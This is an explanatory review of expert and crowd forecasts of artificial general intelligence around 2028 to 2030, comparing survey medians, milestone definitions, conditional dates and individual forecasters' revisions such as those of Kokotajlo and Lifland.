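# Expert Forecasts of AGI by 2028 to 2030: How Far They Agree and What Changes Them

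## What does a forecast of AGI by 2028 to 2030 claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people do. The field has no agreed test for it, so each forecaster has to say what would count as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over about five years. Many company leaders and specialist forecasters now name years around 2028 to 2030, while broad panels of researchers still give dates in the 2040s or later.

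A year such as 2028 is one number from a forecaster's longer answer, and a journalist can accurately quote several different years from the same answer.

### One belief, three headlines

The longer answer is a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. The forecaster assigns a probability to each year and usually some to "never". Here is an invented example.

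| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2100 | 17% | 92% |
| After 2100, or never | 8% | – |

The most likely year (the mode) is 2028, because every other year has a probability below 15%. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is the end of 2031. The 25th percentile, the date by which that chance reaches 25%, is the end of 2028. So "AGI most likely in 2028", "AGI expected by 2031" and "one-in-four chance of AGI by 2028" all accurately describe this forecast. The same forecast gives a 57% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2030.

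The most likely year comes before the median in this forecast because the distribution has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive before today, so there is room for only a year or two before the peak, while the years after it run on for decades. The cumulative probability is only 25% by the end of 2028, the peak year, and because each later year adds less, it doesn't reach 50% until 2031. If the forecaster removed everything after 2040 and scaled the rest up to 100%, the median would move to 2030 and the most likely year would stay at 2028. Doubts about the distant future therefore affect the median but not the most likely year, so a forecast quoted only as a most likely year doesn't show them.

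Real forecasts have this lopsided shape too. Metaculus is a website that pools probability estimates from volunteers. By October 2025, about 1,800 of them had answered Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Their pooled forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2028, 50% by June 2033 and 75% by June 2045. The 25% date is less than five years before the median, while the 75% date is twelve years after it.

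"Median" also has a second meaning, and journalists rarely say which one they are using. A person's median is the halfway point of their distribution. A group's median can be the middle answer when the members' dates are put in order, or the halfway point of the average of everyone's distributions. Under the second method, a minority with very late dates can stretch the averaged distribution toward later years.

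### The milestones behind the dates

Some forecasters are predicting that AI will pass a set of tests, while others are predicting that people will no longer outperform machines in any occupation. The easier of Metaculus' two AGI questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The explainer *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists its four tests: passing a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, scoring 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge (multiple-choice questions that require knowledge of the world), scoring at the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the exam pages, and exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours' worth of play. A single system must pass all four tests, none of which involves doing a job.

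The harder question, "strong AGI" for short, has stricter tests. Manifold, a rival prediction market, has a copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio files. Sarma and colleagues note that some of the Metaculus criteria also include robotics thresholds. Both questions use an early date for AGI's arrival. Metaculus dates weak AGI to the first public description of a system that qualifies, and a credible statement from the developers can be enough to resolve the question.

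Academic surveys have used much more demanding definitions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled published AI researchers since 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which the same holds for every occupation. For both milestones, AI Impacts told them to set aside cases where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

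The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more commercial definition of AGI, which requires a system to be on sale, affordable, and better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

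The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, focuses mainly on when AI takes over AI research, so its first two milestones, the Automated Coder (AC) and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), are set inside a leading AI company. Its stand-in for AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as able to automate all white-collar work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

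| Milestone | What has to be true | Robotics | Cost | Reliability | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI (Metaculus) | One system passes four set tests | No | None stated | Fixed scores, such as 90% on the Winograd test | Public description is enough |
| Strong AGI (Metaculus) | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and further tests | Yes | None stated | Has to pass the Turing test "reliably" | Public announcement is enough |
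| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Implied by "every task" | Below human cost | Better than workers at each task | None; feasibility counts |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | The same for every occupation | Implied by "every occupation" | Below human cost | Better than workers in each occupation | None; feasibility counts |
| AGI (FRI) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | At most 5 times equivalent human labour | On at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Commercially available |
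| AC (AI Futures) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | No | None stated | Whatever would satisfy the company | Inside one company |
| SAR (AI Futures) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | No | None stated | Whatever would satisfy the company | Inside one company |
| TED-AI (AI Futures) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None stated | Top-expert level | None |
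| Minimal AGI (Legg) | An agent does the cognitive things people can typically do | No | None stated | Typical human level | None |

These milestones don't have a simple order of difficulty. TED-AI demands more skill than FRI's AGI, since it has to match the best experts and not just the top tenth of professionals. But a company could have TED-AI running in its own data centre, at ruinous cost and with no customers, and FRI's milestone would still not have been reached. No company will ever face the choice in the definitions of AC and SAR, so outsiders will have to infer what it would choose by looking at how it works.

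The deployment column probably matters most for predicting when ordinary life will change. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is used in widespread products and when it has measurable effects on the economy. Electrification of American factories took two to four decades to measurably raise productivity across the sector, though they warn that software spreads faster than wiring did. On their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Nearly all the milestones in the table concern when a capability first exists.

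### Dates that hold only if something else does

A conditional forecast is one that applies only if some further thing is true. The condition often disappears on the way to the headline.

The 2050 date usually quoted from FRI's expert panel assumes that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives an unconditional chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls between those two years. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two questions need not come from the same people. The forecasts are also for when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI is built.

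The AI Futures Project attaches a different condition. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader who thinks a slowdown is possible has to lower that probability. To use invented figures, if the chance of SAR in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past the end of the year, the overall chance is 70% of 60%, or 42%, which makes arrival in 2027 less likely than not. The adjustment matters because the forecasters call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, and such a pause would break their condition.

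Both conditions make the published date earlier than the date the forecaster would give without them, because each excludes some of the scenarios in which AGI comes late or never.

### How far wording alone can move a date

The pooled forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

It is hard to see how both forecasts could be right. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could seemingly take over every occupation. The gap is only ten years at the early end, where the pooled forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Most of the 69-year gap therefore comes from how much probability respondents assign to very late dates.

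Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but offer several candidates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the labour question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind where "task" does not. And some respondents may have answered about adoption despite the wording. In a review drafted mostly by language models and checked by RAND staff, Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the labour estimate as requiring "economic deployment", which the question expressly rules out.

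The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has persisted through four rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 put HLMI at 2061 and full automation at 2138. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the newest round, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. The gap has narrowed from 77 years to 56, but the survey team still cannot explain it.

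Even when the definition is fixed, the forecast depends on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The first group reached a 50% chance in roughly 2040, 17 years away, and the second in roughly 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls.

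Forecasts that use the same label can also define it differently. For a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the same initials, HLMI, for machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a much weaker requirement than "every" task if the last few tasks are the hard ones. Under an even looser definition, some researchers say the milestone has already been reached. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already exists. The sample is small, so the exact share deserves little weight. But FRI's experts, whose definition specifies occupations and a cost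 ceiling, gave answers that imply only about a 20% chance (25% of their 80%) of something with the same name by 2039.

Settling on one definition would remove only part of the spread between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

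## Do expert forecasts converge on 2028 to 2030?

Expert forecasts mostly do not converge on 2028 to 2030. Outside the AI companies and a small circle of specialists, the median forecasts of published researchers, superforecasters and the Metaculus crowd all fall after 2030, in some cases by about twenty years. Most of these groups now give earlier dates than they did in 2022, which is probably what people mean by convergence. But forecasts can all move earlier without getting closer together, and those that do get closer can still converge on a date well after 2030, such as the late 2040s.

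### The groups and their questions

AI Impacts has the longest series of comparable surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds are identical, so differences in wording can't explain much of the change in answers. The team published the newest answers in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting them in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

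In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the main question on AGI dates, and that nine of those counted as domain experts. They forecast when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. These criteria are close to Metaculus' definition of strong AGI, without the robotics requirement. The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

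These forecasters saw passing tests as a much lower bar than replacing workers. The superforecasters' median date for a system that passes all four tests was 2060. In a follow-up questionnaire, FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters from the tournament who responded gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the experts gave 25%. The questionnaire carried no reward for accuracy.

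FRI's other source is its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. In the next wave, FRI asked about harms and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It then covered health, wealth and happiness in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

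Some of the panel's questions ask experts to predict what other panelists will say, so the answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first reported one result about 2030 as the probability of "rapid" AI progress. According to a reader's note under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected the wording after critics objected, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still answer about 23% if they were also sure that a quarter of the panel would call it rapid.

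Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with an exceptional record who have studied AI more closely than most superforecasters. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 its members gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who has access to experts. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures reaches 50% in about 2042, so even this group, known for early dates, did not have a median near 2030. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a slightly lower 2030 figure of about 28% and says the group's forecasts had moved considerably earlier since 2022. The review includes Metaculus numbers from February 2026, but its Samotsvety forecast is still the one from 2023.

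Metaculus' strong AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasters. 80,000 Hours says its definition of AGI is too strict because it requires robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, and too loose because it doesn't require long-running independent work or original scientific ideas. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

An early 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues places prediction markets' central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. Markets on distant events are hard to interpret because a trader who is right about 2040 may have to wait until 2040 to be paid. The review also describes leaders at the top AI companies as expecting AGI within one to four years, or 2027 to 2030.

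The table sets these forecasts side by side. It also includes the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, which Playtech reports.

| Group | When they answered | Milestone | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (738) | Summer 2022 | HLMI | – | 2059 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers (2,778) | October 2023 | HLMI | About 2032 | 2047 | 80,000 Hours |
| AI researchers (1,580) | December 2024 | HLMI | – | 2042 | Portfolio |
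| XPT experts (about 24) | October 2022 | Four tests | – | 2046 | Hadshar |
| XPT superforecasters (about 33) | October 2022 | Four tests | – | 2060 | Hadshar |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | Strong AGI | – | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Strong AGI | 2029 | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Hard Turing test | About 2029 | About 2042 (interpolated) | Hadshar |
| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | FRI's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | – | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
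| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | FRI's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Prediction markets | Early 2026 | Various | – | 2030s | Sarma and colleagues |
| Cybernews researchers (103) | October 2026 | Well-trained human level, wide range of tasks | – | 2029–2031 (middle answer) | Playtech |
| Company leaders | Early 2026 | Often undefined | – | 2027–2030 (expected arrival) | Sarma and colleagues |

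Forecasts within each group also vary widely around the median. AI Impacts says that respondents in 2023 "disagreed a lot". According to 80,000 Hours, some expected HLMI within a few years and others in hundreds of years. The XPT superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120.

### Most dates are earlier than they were in 2022

Nearly all the change in the median HLMI forecast among AI Impacts' respondents came after 2022. The median moved only from 2061 to 2059 in the six years between the first two surveys, then fell to 2047 in the fourteen months to October 2023. That is a drop of twelve years, or thirteen according to Grace and colleagues, whose figures imply a median of 2060 for the 2022 survey. By December 2024 it had fallen another five years, to 2042. The median for full automation of labour moved 26 years later between the first two surveys, to 2164, before it started to fall.

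Older polls make the trend look less steady. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 whose median answer gave even odds of HLMI around 2040 to 2050. Two surveys from 2018 and 2019 in Hadshar's list have medians of 2068 and 2060. The December 2024 AI Impacts median of 2042 is therefore roughly what a different set of experts gave more than a decade earlier. Expectations may still have changed somewhat, because Müller and Bostrom asked about an easier milestone, machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, rather than every task better and more cheaply.

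The Metaculus crowd's forecasts have moved the most, and they have recently moved later. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2020 the crowd's median for strong AGI was 50 years away, or about 2070. The median was 2040 by October 2022 and 2031 by February 2025. Over the next year it rose to 2033, and the date by which the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance moved from 2027 to 2029. The median wait therefore grew from about six years in February 2025 to about seven in February 2026.

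In October 2022, the Metaculus median for *weak* AGI, the less demanding of its two AGI questions, was already 2028.

### Have the groups moved closer together?

The simplest check is to compare the gap between the earliest and latest group medians at two dates. The calculation below excludes forecasts of weak AGI and full automation of labour, because including them would mostly measure the difference between definitions. It also excludes company leaders, because there is no comparable figure for them from 2022.

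| | October 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest group median | 2040 (Metaculus) | 2033 (Metaculus) |
| Latest group median | 2060 (XPT superforecasters) | 2050 (FRI experts) |
| Gap | 20 years | 17 years |
| Wait expected by the earliest group | About 17 years | About 7 years |
| Wait expected by the latest group | About 37 years | About 24 years |

The gap shrank by three years, which is too little to mean much given how the definitions differ. Even that narrowing depends on treating FRI's conditional date of 2050 as an unconditional one. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 62.5% around 2057. The early 2026 gap would then be about 24 years, wider than in 2022.

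Counting in calendar years also makes the forecasts appear to converge. If one group expects to wait 20 years and another 40, and both halve their estimates, the gap falls from 20 years to 10, although the second group still expects to wait twice as long as the first. Measured as a ratio of waiting times, the disagreement in the table has grown. The group with the latest forecast expected to wait a little over twice as long as the group with the earliest in October 2022, and more than three times as long in early 2026.

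Some pairs of groups have moved closer. The best like-for-like comparison is between AI Impacts' HLMI and Metaculus' strong AGI, since each question kept its definition. The two medians were 19 years apart in the second half of 2022 (2059 and 2040) and about 11 years apart around the start of 2025 (2042 and 2031). The gap has not narrowed steadily, though. In 2020 the Metaculus median was about 2070, later than the 2061 from what was then AI Impacts' most recent survey of researchers. The Metaculus median then became the earlier of the two, and the researchers have since closed part of the gap.

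FRI's superforecasters and experts now nearly agree. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median was 2060, 14 years later than the experts' median of 2046. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' median of 2050. This is the closest any groups in these figures come to converging, but their medians are 17 and 20 years after 2030.

### When the respondents change

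Experts are very unlikely to have moved their forecasts later during the years in which ChatGPT and its successors came out, even though FRI's median went from 2046 in its tournament to 2050 in its panel. The tournament's median came from about 24 people, while the panel's came from a larger group that was chosen differently and answered a different question.

A group's median forecast can move by many years without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five researchers expect AGI in 2030, 2035, 2050, 2060 and 2070. The median is 2050. In the next survey, the researcher who said 2070 doesn't reply, and a newcomer says 2032. The answers are now 2030, 2032, 2035, 2050 and 2060, so the median drops fifteen years to 2035.

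The biggest drop in AI Impacts' forecast, twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the sample widened from two research venues to six. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who replied and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This suggests that the 2023 respondents resembled the people invited that year, but it doesn't show whether those people resembled the ones invited in 2022. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, and there is no clean way to separate a real change of opinion from the effect of the wider sample. The later drop, from 2047 to 2042, is easier to attribute to a change of opinion because both of those surveys drew on six venues.

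Changes in who answers can also hide movement toward earlier dates. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the newest round, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If these researchers tend to expect AGI sooner, as their companies' leaders do, then the people with the earliest dates have been dropping out of the sample, and the median for the whole field is earlier than 2042. Metaculus also has a sampling problem. Anyone can join, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who do are unusually interested in AI.

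Asking the same people twice avoids these problems. FRI has done this, although it asked about AI's impact, not AGI dates. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 means AI is comparable in importance to the rise of humans.

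The Forecasting Research Institute found only a modest rise among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, from an average of 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more and 11% lowered it by more. But the share of these experts who thought level 8 the likeliest rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters switched from mostly favouring "technology of the decade" to mostly favouring "technology of the century".

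When the same people were asked again nine months later, they expected somewhat more from AI. If many of them had become convinced that AGI would arrive by 2030, the averages should have risen well above 8, since most people who expected a machine to outperform top professionals in every desk job would surely think it mattered more than electricity. The scale doesn't capture every change in expected dates, because someone who moved their AGI forecast from 2036 to 2029 could leave their answer about 2040 unchanged. But there can't be very many such experts, because the median expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039.

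### Where 2028 to 2030 does appear

80,000 Hours points out that company leaders have the best view of unreleased systems but also strong reasons to talk up their own work, and that it is often unclear what they mean by AGI. The median expert on FRI's panel expects much less progress than company leaders do, according to Portfolio.

The specialist forecasters at the AI Futures Project give even earlier dates. They all think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks an SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. An SAR is a milestone on the way to AGI, so these dates aren't directly comparable with a survey median for HLMI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)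 describes the most alarmed forecasters as "a small world" whose premises many others dispute.

Many people who follow AI closely enough to forecast its benchmark scores expect AGI after 2030. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides its survey respondents into those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and those who expected it later. In comparing the two groups, Epoch AI noted that Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had recently given a median of around 2031, which would have put him in the later group.

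The Cybernews poll is the only survey of researchers whose median answer falls near the window. In it, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median is therefore just inside the three-to-five-year bracket, which begins in late 2029. The poll's loose definition of AGI probably explains much of this early median. Not all of the researchers assumed that today's methods would be enough, since 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

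Dates around 2028 to 2030 are much more common when forecasts give the year by which AGI has a 25% chance of having arrived. 80,000 Hours uses that measure in its summary table, which lists 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety and about 2032 for the researchers surveyed in 2023. Those four dates span six years, but the fifth group, the XPT superforecasters, is at 2047. The medians for the same groups, excluding company leaders, range from 2031 to 2060. Much of the apparent agreement on the years around 2030 comes from quoting only the early part of each group's distribution.

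80,000 Hours concludes that experts regard AGI before 2030 as "a realistic possibility", while many expect it to take much longer. That description fits Metaculus and Samotsvety, which have both given it a chance of a quarter or more. It is generous for FRI's panel, whose 20% chance by 2039 implies a lower chance by 2030, and it doesn't fit the XPT at all. XPT forecasters also predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030, experts gave 3%, and the five domain experts who answered gave 9%.

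All the group forecasts in the table predate 5 November 2026, when METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. The AI Futures Project published new dates within five days, but FRI's panel had last given its AGI dates six months before the report. Some of the gap between the specialists and the broad panels may therefore come from how recently each answered. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because before METR's report Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in Lifland and colleagues' group, already gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

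## How have individual forecasters changed their dates?

The forecasters with the best-documented records mostly shifted to earlier AGI dates in 2023 and 2024, to later dates during 2025, and back to earlier ones in the first months of 2026. Individual histories show these shifts better than surveys, whose results can change merely because different people answered. Individual histories are still imperfect, because people switch milestones from one interview to the next, and many say "three to five years", which makes the predicted date a year later each year they repeat it.

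### The FutureSearch tracker

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, is the broadest collection of forecast histories. It charts forecasts by 13 named people, the Metaculus crowd and FutureSearch itself. To be included, a person must have made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. They must also mean roughly the same thing by AGI, namely that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most famous people in AI don't qualify, because they rarely give specific dates or revise the ones they do give.

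Between 2023 and early 2025, most people on the chart moved their forecasts earlier, though the researcher Tamay Besiroglu moved his later. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved theirs later, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

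FutureSearch concedes that its definition of AGI only loosely fits what some of these people are forecasting. One may be forecasting an AI that outperforms the best programmers, and another the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The chart also rounds the date of every forecast to one of four dates, so a forecast made in January 2026 can appear under late 2025. The chart's author had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges.

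These shortcuts probably distort the size of the changes more than their direction, because someone who uses the same odd definition twice still shows whether their date moved earlier or later. But the unanimity of early 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks, because FutureSearch doesn't say how many people revised their forecasts in those months, and someone who hasn't changed their mind has little reason to publish a new date. Several of the 13 have also worked together. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027*, and Nikola Jurkovic developed one of its forecasting arguments with Lifland.

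### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published the fullest records of how their forecasts changed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains why people listen to them. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 that proved roughly right. OpenAI hired him about a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Lifland is a superforecaster who ranks first in RAND's forecasting tournament.

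The table gives their median dates for AGI. Most come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures are approximate. They were calculated by moving each man's previous date a year and a half earlier, which is how much both said their forecasts had changed.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
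| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
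| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's first two medians are reconstructions. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The project later inferred medians of about 2070 and 2050 from these figures, qualifying each with "maybe". The ten-point increase in his probability for 2040 therefore moved his estimated median about twenty years earlier.

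Within the same year, he moved his date another twenty years earlier, to 2030. OpenAI published GPT-3 between the two forecasts, which may well explain the change, but the record doesn't include his reason. By then he was also forecasting a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself.

Kokotajlo has since stayed within about four years of that date. His median fell to 2027 in late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, and again there is no further explanation on record. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, saying that an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him. They estimated when AI would max out a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. He suspected, though, that he found this persuasive because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In August 2025 he announced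 a median of the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By November he was saying "around 2030", because the world was moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of 2027 when the team began writing, but that it had moved later by the time he published the scenario in April 2025. The team kept 2027 because they still thought it was at or near the most likely year, and because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

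Many journalists missed the difference between the most likely year and the median. In January 2026 Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the *Guardian*'s, said that Kokotajlo's team had moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model, which then used Lifland's assumptions by default. Kokotajlo's own AGI median moved back by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to December 2030.

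Since 2021, Lifland has changed his forecast much more than Kokotajlo has. That year Lifland put AGI at about 2060, partly because he assumed that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. He moved his date to 2050 in July 2022, after badly underestimating how well models would do on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

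He is less clear about why he made the next two changes. He writes "I forget exactly why" about the drop to 2038, but suggests it was probably because of GPT-4 and perhaps because Ajeya Cotra, another well-known forecaster, had shortened her timeline. He doesn't fully remember why he moved to 2035 either, but thinks it was at least partly because he spent time around people with earlier dates.

From December 2024, most of Lifland's revisions followed the results of his team's forecasting models. The early versions gave earlier dates than he had expected, and AI systems also scored higher than he had guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. In July 2025 he moved his date later by two years, after the team corrected its model. A pseudonymous critic called titotal had found mistakes in it, for which Lifland and Kokotajlo promised a $500 bounty. Lifland also cited "downlift", presumably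 METR's finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved his date to 2035 because of results from an unfinished version of a new model.

Both men reversed direction in the spring and moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's time horizons as its main evidence. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. These horizons had been growing faster than either man had assumed. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The update mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February. It also mentions that some researchers at AI companies kept saying, publicly and privately, that AI would soon automate AI research, though the project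 says it gives such claims only a little weight.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also began to assume in every forecast that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Some of them had been assuming no slowdown, while the project's documents implied the opposite. Part of the August change may therefore come from the new assumption.

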